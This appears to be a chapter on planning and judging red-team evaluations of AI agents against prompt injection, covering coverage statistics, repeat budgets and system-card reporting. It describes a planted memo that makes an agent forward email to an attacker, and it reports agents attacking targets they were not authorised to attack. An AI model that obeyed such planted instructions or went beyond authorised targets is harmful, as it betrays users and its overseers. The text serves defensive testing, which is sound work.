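Coverage depends on which factors and values the testers list. The pairwise set of 12 runs covers all 119 pairs for the email assistant under its original system prompt. If the testers add a second system prompt to the list but run nothing new, there are 153 pairs, and the same 12 runs contain 136 of them, so coverage drops to 89%. The tests are no worse than before, but the figure now reflects that they all used the same prompt. Anyone can therefore raise a coverage figure by leaving a factor off the list.

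The denominator excludes attacks that nobody has thought of. Chang and colleagues say that their nine properties don't cover every way attacks can differ. They suggest two possible additions: whether the attack arrives as text, an image or sound, and whether it spreads between agents. One more two-valued property would add 36 pairs to the 144.

A weak attack also counts as much toward coverage as a strong one, so a prompt from an old list and an adaptive attack would both mark the same combination as covered. Coverage is therefore best used to find gaps. Evidence that a covered combination is safe has to come from the strength of the attack and the number of attempts.

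Programmers have long measured what share of their code a set of tests runs, and researchers adapted the idea to neural networks. Neuron coverage is the share of a network's neurons that at least one test input activates above a chosen threshold. DeepGauge and DeepCT later added measures based on ranges of activation and on combinations of neurons within a layer.

Neuron coverage is a weak analogue of code coverage. A test has to run a line of code to reveal a mistake in it, but a neuron doesn't usually do one separate job, and a test set can activate every neuron without including an input that the network gets wrong. Li and colleagues criticised neuron coverage measures because dividing activations into ranges creates a space with few natural inputs and many adversarial ones, and because coverage had no correlation with errors on natural inputs.

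Cody and colleagues reject the second criticism based on their digit experiment. However, they counted combinations of four image features, not neurons. Their result supports measuring coverage over well-chosen features, but it isn't evidence for neuron coverage.

Before relying on a coverage measure, testers can check whether it predicts failures on a system like theirs. They would run several test sets of the same size but different coverage and see whether those with higher coverage find more failures. The earlier comparison of pairwise and random test sets for image and question errors was close to this kind of check.

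### Estimating what remains undiscovered

The pattern of past discoveries gives testers some idea of how many failures are left to find, which coverage can't measure. If nearly every successful attack exposes a weakness that testers already know about, few easily found weaknesses are left, but if new ones keep turning up, there are probably more.

The Good–Turing estimate, a standard tool in statistics, puts a number on this. It says that the chance that the next discovery will be new is about

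f₁ / n,

where n is the number of discoveries so far and f₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once. Suppose 30 successful attacks on the email assistant come from nine weaknesses, four of which appeared only once. The chance that the next success will expose a tenth weakness is then about 4/30, or 13%. A related formula by the statistician Anne Chao estimates the smallest likely number of unseen kinds as f₁²/(2f₂), where f₂ is the number of kinds seen exactly twice. If two of the weaknesses appeared twice, at least 16/4 = 4 more probably exist.

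Both formulas assume that discoveries are independent and that future attempts will resemble past ones. An attacker who finds one weakness and then tries many variations on it breaks the first assumption, and the repeats make the search look more complete than it is. A covering array avoids repeating combinations, which makes the search look less complete than it is. Testers should therefore base the estimate on randomly chosen attempts. They must also group successes by cause, not by name. Iyer and colleagues found the attack GCG under 29 different names, so counting by name would have made one common attack look like many rare ones.

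Iyer and colleagues' catalogue gives a rough discovery rate for the whole field. For each half-year, they calculated the share of attacks mentioned in that period's papers that those papers had introduced. The share fell from 27% in the second half of 2023 to 15% in the second half of 2024, then rose to 20% in the first half of 2026. Researchers therefore do not appear to be running out of new attacks. But they publish papers because they have something new, so the attacks in those papers are not a random sample and can't show how many attack types are still unknown. In a check, the extraction software also missed about 11% of the attacks, mostly lesser-known ones.

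If two teams search separately, their overlap provides another estimate. When one team finds n₁ failures, the other finds n₂, and m are the same, the total is about

n₁ × n₂ / m.

Ecologists use this method to estimate animal populations: they catch, mark and release some animals, then count how many in the next catch have marks. The ABJAttack results described earlier allow a small check of the method. Two assistant models gave 44 and 42 successes, with 18 in common, so the formula gives 44 × 42 / 18 ≈ 103. This is more than the total of 100 requests, but it suggests that almost all of them were breakable. The two assistants together broke only 68 requests, and using all four raised the number to 88, which is consistent with the estimate that many successes remained to be found.

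This estimate assumes that the teams work independently and that every failure is equally easy to find. Teams that use the same tools will find many of the same failures, which makes the estimated total too low. The estimate is also too low when some failures are hard for everyone to find. It leaves out failures that both teams' methods would always miss, however large the overlap is.

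## Dividing a budget between more combinations and more repeats

Most plans for the email assistant so far have used 100 attempts per configuration. Testers with fewer attempts must choose between trying more configurations and repeating each one more often.

### What a run of failed attacks can prove

Language models often respond differently to the same input, so one attempt per configuration may not be enough. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on harmful requests and found that a single answer led to the same verdict as repeated sampling 92.5% of the time. The paper recommends at least three samples per prompt. Three samples may be enough to see whether a model usually refuses, but they are far too few to show that it almost always does.

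Let p be the chance that an attack succeeds in one configuration. If attempts are independent, the chance that all n of them fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with seeing no successes:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If the true success rate were above this bound, all n attempts would fail less than one time in 20, so testers can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below it.

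| Attempts, all unsuccessful | Upper bound on the attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 12 | 22.1% |
| 36 | 8.0% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

For more than about 30 attempts, the bound is close to 3 divided by the number of attempts, so halving it takes about twice as many attempts. The bound applies only to the attack the testers used.

### Three ways to spend 432 attempts

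With 432 attempts, the testers could run the 12-configuration pairwise set 36 times, the 36-configuration set for triples 12 times, or the full grid once. The last column of the table covers the shared-document attack, which needs a document, memory and permission to send. Its figures are based on the assumption that the attack succeeds in 10% of attempts on configurations that have all three.

| Plan | Bound for each configuration if no attack succeeds | Triples covered | Attempts with all three conditions | Chance of seeing the document attack succeed |
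|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 configurations, 36 attempts each | 8.0% | 228 of 439 | 0 | 0% |
| 36 configurations, 12 attempts each | 22.1% | 439 of 439 | 12 | 72% |
| 432 configurations, 1 attempt each | 95% | 439 of 439 | 36 | 98% |

If every attack fails, the first plan supports a fairly strong claim about 12 configurations and none about the other 420. The second supports a weaker claim about each of 36 configurations, which together include every triple. The third covers all 432 configurations but can't show that any particular one is safe.

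The full grid is still the best of the three plans at finding a failure when nobody knows where it is. The second plan's 36 configurations combine the document attack's three conditions only once, with the tool-call policy on. If that policy stops the attack, the second plan will miss it, while the full grid still has 24 attempts under the other two defence settings, with a 92% chance that at least one succeeds.

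Besides the attempts themselves, tuning the attacks takes 6,000 queries for the first plan and 18,000 for each of the others. Testers who have already tuned the 36 attacks can move from the second plan to the third without any more queries, although they have to set up 12 times as many configurations. They also have to check any successes, because a judge that wrongly marks 1% of failed attempts as successes would produce about four false positives in 432 attempts.

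The bounds in the table apply to one configuration at a time. If all 12 configurations in the first plan had true rates of 8%, the chance that at least one showed no successes would be 46% (1 − 0.95¹²). To have 95% confidence in all 12 bounds together, testers can divide the 5% error rate by 12, which raises each bound from 8.0% to 14.1%.

Pooling the results gives 432 attempts with no successes, for which the formula gives a bound of 0.7%. This bound holds for every tested configuration only if they all have the same success rate, and there is little reason to expect that, since their defences and permissions differ. Otherwise it limits only their average. In the first plan, for example, one configuration could have a success rate of 8% and the other 11 a rate of zero. The average would be below 0.7%, and there would still be a 5% chance of seeing no successes. In the third plan, the same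 would be true if the attack worked 95% of the time in one configuration and never in the others.

### When repeats are not independent

Jun Wen Leong's *Injection-Execution Dissociation* describes an experiment on memory attacks in which the many repeats were far from independent. An agent searched a document store that contained a fake compliance memo with a rule to forward all outgoing email to an outside address. The agent saved this rule in its first session and did harmless tasks in the next two. In the fourth, the user asked it to draft a status email, and the attack succeeded if the agent sent an email to the attacker.

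In April 2026 Leong tested nine open-weight models under seven conditions (no defence and six defences), with and without the attack. Leong ran each combination 40 times, for a total of 9 × 7 × 2 × 40 = 5,040 runs. The table shows the attack success rates, first for all nine models and then without two whose results Leong could not reproduce later.

| Condition | Nine models | Seven models |
|---|---|---|
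| No defence | 88.6% | 99.6% |
| Each of four filters on the user's input or the retrieved documents | 88.9% | 100% |
| Security rules added to the system prompt | 77.8% | 100% |
| No tool for recalling memories | 11.1% | 0% |

In 62 of the 63 combinations of model and condition, the attack succeeded either every time or never. The nine-model averages suggest that the added rules help a little and that removing the recall tool leaves some risk only because they include the two models whose results did not reproduce.

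With no defence, one of the two models, QwQ-32B, drafted the email to the attacker in April but never sent it in 40 runs. If those runs had been independent, the true success rate would have been below 7.2% with 95% confidence. In June, the attack succeeded in 10 of 10 runs on the same machine, with the same weights and serving software version. The June sessions had a different calendar date, and a one-token difference in the model's reasoning then changed the name under which it stored a memory. The other model, Qwen-3.5-122B, sent the email in 60 of 60 runs after one start of the server and in 0 of 5 after another. Leong could not find the cause in either case.

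More repeats in April would not have revealed the problem. Leong had set the temperature to zero and used one long-running server, so the 40 runs mostly repeated the same calculation. If ρ is the correlation between two attempts in the same environment, n attempts there are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, for instance, 40 attempts in one environment are worth about two. Four attempts in each of ten environments are worth 16, although the total is the same. For the email assistant, testers could restart the software between batches, run them on different days, and include each software version that users might have. Leong likewise recommends spreading runs over fresh starts of the server, and says that the effective number of observations is closer to the number of models than to 5,040.

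Repeats also can't reveal a fault in the test software. In an earlier set of tests on hosted models, a bug in Leong's memory tool discarded the attacker's rule before the agent could recall it. GPT-5.1 sent the email in 0 of 10 runs with the bug and in all 10 without it.

### Why the highest success rate is usually too high

Testers looking for the worst case will pick the highest success rate in their results. That rate tends to be too high, because an attack can come first partly through luck. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomised experiments, explains it with Jensen's inequality, which implies that the expected maximum of several noisy estimates is at least as high as the maximum of their true values.

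Suppose every configuration of the email assistant has a true attack success rate of 20%. With 12 configurations and 36 attempts each, the highest observed rate will be about 31% on average. With 36 configurations and 12 attempts each, it will be about 47%. With one attempt in each of the 432 configurations, it will almost certainly be 100%. The highest observed rate overstates the true rate by more as testers compare more configurations and give each one fewer attempts.

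The remedy is to choose the combination with the highest rate in one set of attempts, then measure its rate again on a fresh set. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, measured the bias this way on 14 benchmarks of model ability, picking the top model on half of the tasks and scoring it again on the other half. The two scores differed by 2.38 percentage points on average. A correction based on resampling the first half reduced the error to 0.73 points. Such a correction is useful when fresh tests are impossible, but the evaluators of an email assistant can usually run more attempts.

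Fresh attempts give an unbiased estimate of the selected attack's success rate, but another attack may be stronger. Testers should therefore report the result as the highest confirmed rate, not as the system's worst case. If the attacker could use all the attacks in turn, testers can also report how often at least one succeeds, along with the number of attempts.

Testers need to confirm the judge's verdict too. *The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026) tested four jailbreak methods that build attacks by repeated trial. The share of prompts counted as successful fell by 12 to 24 percentage points when the judge had to give a "harmful" verdict ten times in a row instead of once. The share did not fall when the judge's randomness was turned off, so the judge's randomness caused the drop. Requiring ten verdicts out of ten is too strict for measuring risk, since an attacker may need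 only one success. But the result is a good reason for a person to read the answers behind the highest success rates.

A success rate can be lower on fresh tests because the first result was lucky, but also because the model or the definition of success changed. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) reports failing to reproduce some published attack success rates, and notes that studies define success differently and that the original tests may have used older, more vulnerable models. A confirmation run should therefore keep the same model version, judge and definition of success.

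### Screening first and repeating later

Testers can combine the advantages of the three plans by working in two stages. They first test many configurations with a few attempts each, then use the rest of the budget on those whose success rate is high or still uncertain.

Leong did this with 29 hosted models, using the repaired software and 10 runs per model. Four models stored the attacker's address but never sent the email in those runs, so Leong ran each of them another 30 times. GPT-5.5 then sent the email in 8 of the 30 runs, while the other three had no successes after 40 runs each. The change in GPT-5.5's results may be due to chance, because an attack that works 20% of the time has an 11% chance of failing ten times in a row.

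However, those three models had sent almost no email of any kind. The user had asked only for a draft and supplied no content. When Leong supplied the content and asked the models to send the email, the attack succeeded in 20 of 20 runs on GPT-5.4, 5 of 20 on GPT-5.6 Sol and 6 of 20 on Claude Haiku 4.5. For GPT-5.4, the 30 extra repeats had lowered the upper bound on the success rate from 26% to 7%, but a small change in the task then raised the success rate to 100%. The second stage should therefore include stronger or different attacks as well as more repeats.

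For the email assistant, a plan with 432 attempts might look like this:

1. Run the 36-configuration set with six attempts per configuration, or 216 in all.
2. Choose six configurations for the second stage: the three with the most successes, the one that could do the most harm, and two at random from those with no successes.
3. If the six do not include every defence setting, replace one of the random choices to fill the gap.
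4. Tune a stronger attack for each of the six, and run it 36 times.

With six attempts per configuration, the screen has an 88% chance of at least one success if the attack works 30% of the time, but only a 47% chance if it works 10% of the time. Six failures leave an upper bound of 39% on the attack's success rate, so the screen can't show that a configuration is safe. The random choices help show how much the screen misses.

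Step 3 matters because a defence may stop all the attacks in the screen only because it recognises them. If the testers used untuned attacks in the first stage, they would need at most six tuned ones in the second. At 500 queries each, those would take at most 3,000 queries instead of 18,000. As a control, running the original attacks on the same six configurations would take another 216 attempts.

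Testers should also decide in advance when to stop. If they stop at the first success and estimate the success rate as one divided by the number of attempts, their estimate for an attack that succeeds 20% of the time will be 40% on average. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) recommends adding samples until the interval around the estimate narrows to a width chosen beforehand. Estimating a success rate near 30% with a margin of 10 percentage points either way takes about 80 attempts.

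### Letting early results guide the rest

Testers can also use a computer to work out how to divide the remaining attempts. The best division depends on whether they want to estimate the average risk or the worst case.

To estimate an average success rate, evaluators should make more attempts on the configurations whose results vary most. If a configuration's success rate is p, the variance of a single attempt is p(1 − p), which is highest when p is 50%. Under Neyman allocation, each configuration gets attempts in proportion to √(p(1 − p)), multiplied by its share of expected attacks if the average is weighted. With equal weights, a configuration with a success rate of 50% gets about 3.6 times as many attempts as one with a rate of 2%.

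The true rates are unknown, so *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimates them from a short pilot in which every task gets the same number of attempts. A task with no successes in the pilot would seem to have no variance, so the paper uses a hierarchical model, which treats the tasks' success rates as draws from a common distribution and estimates that distribution from all the results. A task with no successes then keeps a small estimated variance, and the method always gives it at least one more attempt.

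The researchers tested the method on 107 combinations of model and benchmark, with 1,024 recorded answers to each problem. Compared with equal allocation, it reduced the variance of the average score by 12.8% at 8 attempts per problem and by 33.6% at 64. Equal allocation would need about 96 attempts per problem to match the method's precision at 64. If the true success rates were known in advance, the reduction would be about 60%. The method did slightly worse than equal allocation on one of the 107 combinations.

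These tests covered mathematics, science and programming, not attacks, and the method is designed to estimate an average. It would be poor at finding rare failures because it gives the fewest attempts to tasks that nearly always have the same result. A tester looking for the worst case would do better to favour configurations whose success rate could still be high, including those with few attempts so far.

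Testers can also adapt their choice of attack as results come in. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) studies how to choose from a fixed library of attacks when the number of attempts is limited. Past success rates provided a good starting order, and results from the current test helped to correct it when the model or defence was new. This approach can help testers find a successful attack sooner, but configurations are harder to compare fairly when some get more attempts than others.

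### Predicting configurations from one another

A hierarchical model can also improve estimates for configurations with few attempts. In a simple version, the testers use the results from all configurations to fit two numbers, a and b, that describe how success rates vary. The estimate for one configuration is then

(successes + a) / (attempts + a + b).

Suppose a is 1 and b is 9, so the average rate is 10%. A configuration with 3 successes in 12 attempts has an observed rate of 25% and an estimated rate of 4/22, or 18%. With 9 successes in 36 attempts, the observed rate is the same, but the estimate rises to 22% because more attempts provide more evidence. The estimate for an untested configuration is the average, 10%. More detailed versions include the effects of the model, the attack and the defence, so predictions differ between untested configurations.

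The UK AI Security Institute provides software for hierarchical models, described in *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025). *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares these models with three other methods, including the cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole groups of related results. On a benchmark for agents, the hierarchical models' estimates of how much reasoning helped were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than the cluster bootstrap's.

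In *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026) used a hierarchical model to estimate how much a language model's score depends on the wording of the prompt, using only a small part of the full table of prompts and questions. With 300 results from a general knowledge benchmark, the error in the estimated spread of scores was 3.7 percentage points, compared with 8.5 for a standard method using the same data. The experiments varied only the prompts, and the hierarchical model doesn't account for some questions being harder than others.

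All of these predictions rely on untested configurations resembling tested ones. They can miss a failure that occurs only in a new combination, as can TestifAI, which predicts the results of three changes from smaller tests. Leong's results would also have been hard to model this way because almost every success rate was 0% or 100% and the nine models had been chosen because they were vulnerable. Testers can use predictions to decide which configurations to try next, but they should report predicted and measured rates separately.

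## Justifying the selection and judging someone else's

Other people can judge the selection only if the testers publish a written justification with the results, because a table of attack success rates doesn't show what the testers left out or why. They should write most of the justification before the first run, because afterwards it is easy to find a reason for leaving out combinations that gave bad results.

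### What to write down

The record should contain:

1. the threat model, including whether the attacker can practise on the system
2. every factor and value that the testers considered, including those they held fixed
3. the values and combinations they excluded, with a reason for each
4. the impossible combinations, in a separate list, with the constraint behind each one
5. the strength of coverage, both as planned and as exercised in the runs
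6. the attack effort for each configuration: the queries or hours spent on tuning, what the attackers knew about the defence, and when they stopped
7. the number of attempts, and how many separate environments they ran in
8. the events that require retesting, such as a new model version, tool or defence.

For an agent, the second item should identify the model, the harness that turns the model's outputs into actions, and the scaffold that adds tools, memory and other services. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent into these three parts.

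The reason for an exclusion determines what readers can infer from it. Leaving out an attack that needs the model's weights doesn't weaken the evaluation if the attacker can't get them. Leaving out a setting that nobody will ship is justified until the product changes. If the testers ran out of money, the security of the excluded combination is unknown. Expecting a combination to be safe is the weakest reason to exclude it.

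Testers can work out in advance how much work retesting will take. In the 36-run set for the email assistant, each model appears in 12 runs. If model A is updated, testers have to repeat its 12 runs and retune 12 attacks, one for each combination of attack family and defence. Adding a fourth defence takes at least 12 new runs, because it has to be tested with every combination of attack family and model.

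### What OpenAI reports about GPT-6 Astra

Developers of large models usually describe their safety tests in a system card, a document published with the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers a model with advanced hacking abilities. The table shows four of the tests from that card.

| Test | Attacks | Production safeguards | Result for Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed jailbreak prompts | Written by other models to break earlier GPT models | Off | Refused 91.5% to 98.3%, depending on the topic |
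| Prompt injection benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan | 1,810 selected attacks on coding, computer-use and tool-using agents | On | 8.5% attack success rate within 15 attempts |
| Automated search for jailbreaks | Known attacks, variations on them, and new ones | On | Found new jailbreaks, which OpenAI then countered |
| Tests by four private firms | Human experts and automated tools | On | No jailbreak met OpenAI's criteria for severity |

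OpenAI explains that the first test measures only one layer of protection. It also describes the attackers' advantages in some detail. Its testers could often read the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, which outsiders can't. One part of the automated search used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours, counting only the model under attack. This total doesn't show how evenly OpenAI spread the effort over different attacks and settings.

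Evaluators sometimes explain why they excluded a test. OpenAI dropped two older prompt injection tests because recent models had saturated them, with nearly all scores close to the maximum. Such tests no longer help to compare models, although they can still catch a new version that has become worse. OpenAI also skipped the most demanding biology tests for GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model, because Luna had scored below an older model on every easier one. Stating this reason lets readers judge the inference for themselves. OpenAI also left Luna out of a test of how well models control their written reasoning, and the only reason it gave was that previous system cards did the same.

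The wording of a task can matter as much as the choice of model. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test in July 2026. OpenAI then built a test that gives a model a very hard hacking problem and plants an easier target that the model isn't authorised to attack. In its launch post, OpenAI reports that Astra went beyond its authorised target in 0% of cases. In the system card, OpenAI adds that the test used only two planted services and that a rate of zero doesn't show that Astra would respect every boundary.

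The UK AI Security Institute, whose results OpenAI includes in the card, tested a different situation, simulating a hard hacking exercise in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled it out more explicitly. The institute cautions that Astra often suspected it was in a simulation, and that nobody yet knows how much this affected its actions. Even so, testing only the more explicit instructions would have produced a rate thirty times lower.

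### An email agent under attack

OpenAI later added tests of dots, always-on agents that run on Astra and read their users' email, much like the assistant in the running example. In one automated test, each agent received 500 emails, of which 166 were attacks. No attack succeeded in 100 runs. In another, an attacking model refined a single email using feedback from earlier attempts, and failed in all 2,638 attempts. The attacker knew the agent's tools and its confirmation policy, the rules for when the agent must ask the user before acting.

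The 16,600 attack emails in the first test make the evidence look stronger than it is. All 166 attacks in a run targeted the same agent, so the 100 runs are a safer count of independent trials. With 100 trials, the upper bound on the chance that such a mailbox contains a successful attack is 3%.

The two tests also leave out the case where an attacker adapts to feedback while earlier attack emails build up in the agent's context. In the first test, emails could build up, but the attacker didn't use feedback to refine them. In the second, the attacker learned from feedback, but each attempt was made on a fresh agent that had seen none of the earlier emails.

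Human testers did find weaknesses. According to OpenAI, their attacks typically had to combine a lot of preparation with either a very permissive user prompt or advanced techniques across several surfaces (the apps and channels through which an agent can be reached). OpenAI changed the confirmation policy, and the changes worked in the selected scenarios it retested. A full record would list those scenarios, because the new policy could also affect the ones that weren't retested.

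### What Anthropic reports

Anthropic organises the prompt injection tests in one of its system cards by surface. The contents list has separate entries for coding, computer use and browser use, so readers can look up the surface that their own product uses. It also has entries for outside testers and for a live bug bounty, which pays people to find attacks.

Anthropic also found that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where the system prompt contains safety instructions, than through the API without a system prompt. The better result depends on Anthropic's prompt, so a company that builds its own assistant on the API would need to test its own prompt.

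Safeguards can also change how models compare. In its card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic says that its safeguards close a gap between models in practice. Astra's card has a similar result from tests in which agents did office work with many chances to go wrong. Adding a confirmation policy cut the share of runs with harmful outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 3.4% to 3.0% for Astra, which narrowed the gap between them from 15.4 points to 5.

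Developers sometimes apply the results from one configuration to another. Anthropic describes how well Mythos 5 resists attacks on agents and extends the result to a related model with the words "and by extension Fable 5". This is reasonable if the two models are the same in every respect that affects how well the attacks work. A justification record should list the differences between the models and explain why they don't matter.

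### Official guidance

NIST, which publishes the attack taxonomy described at the start, offers methods for choosing combinations. Its project with Virginia Tech, *Combinatorial Testing for AI-Enabled Systems*, provides courses, papers and a tool for measuring data coverage. The project aims to show that a test environment adequately covers the conditions a system will meet in use. NIST calls existing coverage measures "terribly inadequate" for many of the problems with autonomous systems.

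The project sets no minimum strength and doesn't require anyone to report coverage. Its main example is a self-driving car handling rain, fog, pedestrians and road signs, with no attacker involved. Security testers can use the same methods, but they have to add the attacker's choices as factors and allow for attackers who adapt.

Reid and colleagues wrote their report with Australian government funding. They don't make policy recommendations or require coverage of combinations either, but they list the evaluation of multi-agent systems among the gaps that researchers and standards bodies need to fill. They also point out that some failures arise between agents from different organisations, outside any one organisation's controls. If the email assistant corresponds with a supplier's agent, for instance, the company can't list every value of the supplier's settings and can only record which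 outside agents it tested.

### A coverage statement for the email assistant

Chang and colleagues, who audited the prompt injection benchmarks, call for explicit coverage claims. The company with the email assistant could write one in a single page. The results in this example are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Release build; an appendix lists the exact model files, system prompt and temperature |
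| Threat model | An outsider wants a confidential figure from the mailbox. They can send email, share documents and publish web pages. They can practise on their own account but see only the assistant's final output |
| Factors varied | Attack family (4 values), model (3), entry point (3), defence (3), memory (2), outgoing actions (2) |
| Excluded: outside the threat model | Attacks that need the model's weights or gradients |
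| Excluded: no plans to ship | Both defences together; fine-tuned models |
| Excluded: cost | Other wordings of the system prompt |
| Known gap | Calendar invitations, which the assistant reads but the testers did not originally list |
| Impossible combinations | None; all 432 configurations can run |
| Configurations run | 39: the 36-run set for triples, plus three runs of the shared-document attack, one for each defence value |
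| Planned coverage | All 119 pairs, all 439 triples, and 530 of 900 four-way combinations (59%) |
| Exercised coverage | The input filter blocked every plain instruction in three configurations. Of the 362 triples that don't involve the filter, the runs exercised 355 (98%) |
| Attack effort | 36 attacks, each tuned with 500 queries by testers who had a description of the defence |
| Repeats | 100 attempts per configuration, in ten batches with a restart before each |
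| Retest after | Any new model version or file, edit to the system prompt, new tool or entry point, or change to a defence |

Repeating the three blocked configurations with the filter off would cover the seven missing triples and would take 300 attempts. The three extra runs would need no new tuning, because they reuse attacks from the 36-run set.

### Questions for a reviewer

Someone judging an evaluation can ask the following questions in order. The early ones can be answered from the test plan alone, but the later ones require the results.

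1. Are any of the product's settings absent? Reviewers can compare the list of factors with the product's manual. A switch that users can see but the testers never mention is a warning sign. So is a factor tested only at its easiest value. When OpenAI gave its email agents a series of tasks with changing permissions, the share of runs with moderate violations rose from 8.6% with five tasks between the first and the last to 19.7% with ten. Protection can also differ between interfaces. OpenAI's monitor for unauthorised actions doesn't cover Astra in one of its programming interfaces, and in another it can't pause some of the conversations it flags.

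2. Are the attacks convenient? The sign is a list of attacks that is older than the defence, or that somebody built to break a different system. The fixed jailbreak prompts in Astra's card are an example. GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 5.8% of those in one biology category, while Astra refused 97.3%. OpenAI says that low scores for the older models are expected, because the attackers had designed the prompts to break them. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI hadn't used to train Astra, which is some evidence that the improvement is real. But the size of the gap depends on how the prompts were chosen, and a fair comparison would also need attacks tuned on Astra.

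3. How hard did the attackers try? A success rate without a number of attempts is a warning sign. In one internal test, Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect prompt injections on average, so about 0.21% succeeded. Fifteen independent attempts at that rate would succeed at least once about 3.1% of the time, compared with 8.5% in the Gray Swan test. More attempts can't explain the whole difference, so the two tests must also differ in their attacks or settings.

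4. Does each comparison change one thing? OpenAI compared its email agents with its coding agent, Codex, and found similarly low rates of severe misbehaviour. But the two had different software, different confirmation policies, and different priorities for those policies. One change might have made the agents riskier while another made them safer.

5. Did the planned combinations occur? Reviewers can ask for the logs of a few runs, chosen at random, and check that the model read the injected text.

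6. Does an average hide a bad cell? The sign is an overall rate with no breakdown and no maximum. In the office tests, the confirmation policy lowered Astra's overall rate of harmful outcomes from 3.4% to 3.0%. The rate for leaking data was 4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it. That increase is small and may be noise, but a company worried mainly about leaks would learn from the breakdown that the policy gave it no visible benefit.

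7. Do the results describe the current system? Missing version numbers and dates are the sign here. For GPT-5.6 Sol's attacks on forbidden targets, OpenAI gives a rate of 48% in the launch post and 55.4% in the system card. A later version of the test produced 59.6%. The difference could come from the version of the test, the model's effort setting or the definition of an attack, and only a record of all three would settle it.

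8. Does the claim go beyond the tests? Words such as "robust", "immune" and "solved" are the sign, if no configuration comes with them. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a 0% attack success rate across 129 browser scenarios. If each scenario counts as one independent attempt, that is compatible with a true rate of up to 2.3%. In Gray Swan's more general test, attacks on the same model succeeded 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts. It is tempting to set this beside Astra's 8.5%, but the two figures are comparable only if the attacks and scenarios were the same.

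An evaluation with a fault in one answer can still be useful. If the attacks were weak, for example, the successful ones still count as evidence of a problem, although the failed ones prove little. Reviewers can then ask for a few extra runs to address the fault before asking for a new evaluation.

### Whether to publish what nobody tested

A list of untested combinations helps customers, but attackers can read it too.

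The main reason to publish is that customers make decisions based on these results. A customer who knows that nobody tested calendar invitations can turn that feature off or test it first. Outside researchers can also fill the gaps. In a post before the launch of Astra, OpenAI said it wanted to be transparent about the remaining risks. Some readers want more detail. In *GPT 5.5*, the blogger thezvi called the system card for an earlier OpenAI model "stingy" compared with Anthropic's.

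Detailed results can also match what happens in practice. VentureBeat describes a prompt injection that made Cowork, an Anthropic product, send out private data through a web domain that its sandbox allowed. The magazine connects this with the finding in Anthropic's system card that persistent attackers succeed more than half the time. A customer who had read only that the product resists prompt injection would have had less reason to limit what the product could access.

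The argument for withholding the list is that it shows attackers where the defenders haven't looked. Suppose the company had run only the 12-run pairwise set, found no successful attacks, and published the 211 triples that the set doesn't cover. An attacker looking for a three-way failure could start with those and put off the other 228, which removes about half of the search. This helps little if the attacker can make thousands of attempts on their own account, but it matters more when each attempt is slow or risks exposing them. A short, specific gap would help even more, because it shows the attacker exactly where to begin.

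OpenAI publishes a summary of its internal report on safeguards, withholding details that could help attackers. It keeps its detailed biological attack scenarios private but has shown them to selected outside experts. This protects the scenarios, although the public has to trust the experts' judgement and OpenAI's choice of experts.

For most products, the best policy is to publish the factors, the values, the strength of coverage and every exclusion that customers can act on. The company can give reviewers the exact list of untested configurations under a confidentiality agreement, with a date by which it will test the most worrying ones. Combinations known to fail need different treatment, because publishing a working attack before there is a fix puts users at immediate risk. The company with the email assistant should disclose the gap for calendar invitations straight away, because attackers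 with an account can easily discover that the assistant reads invitations, while customers may not know that nobody has tested this.
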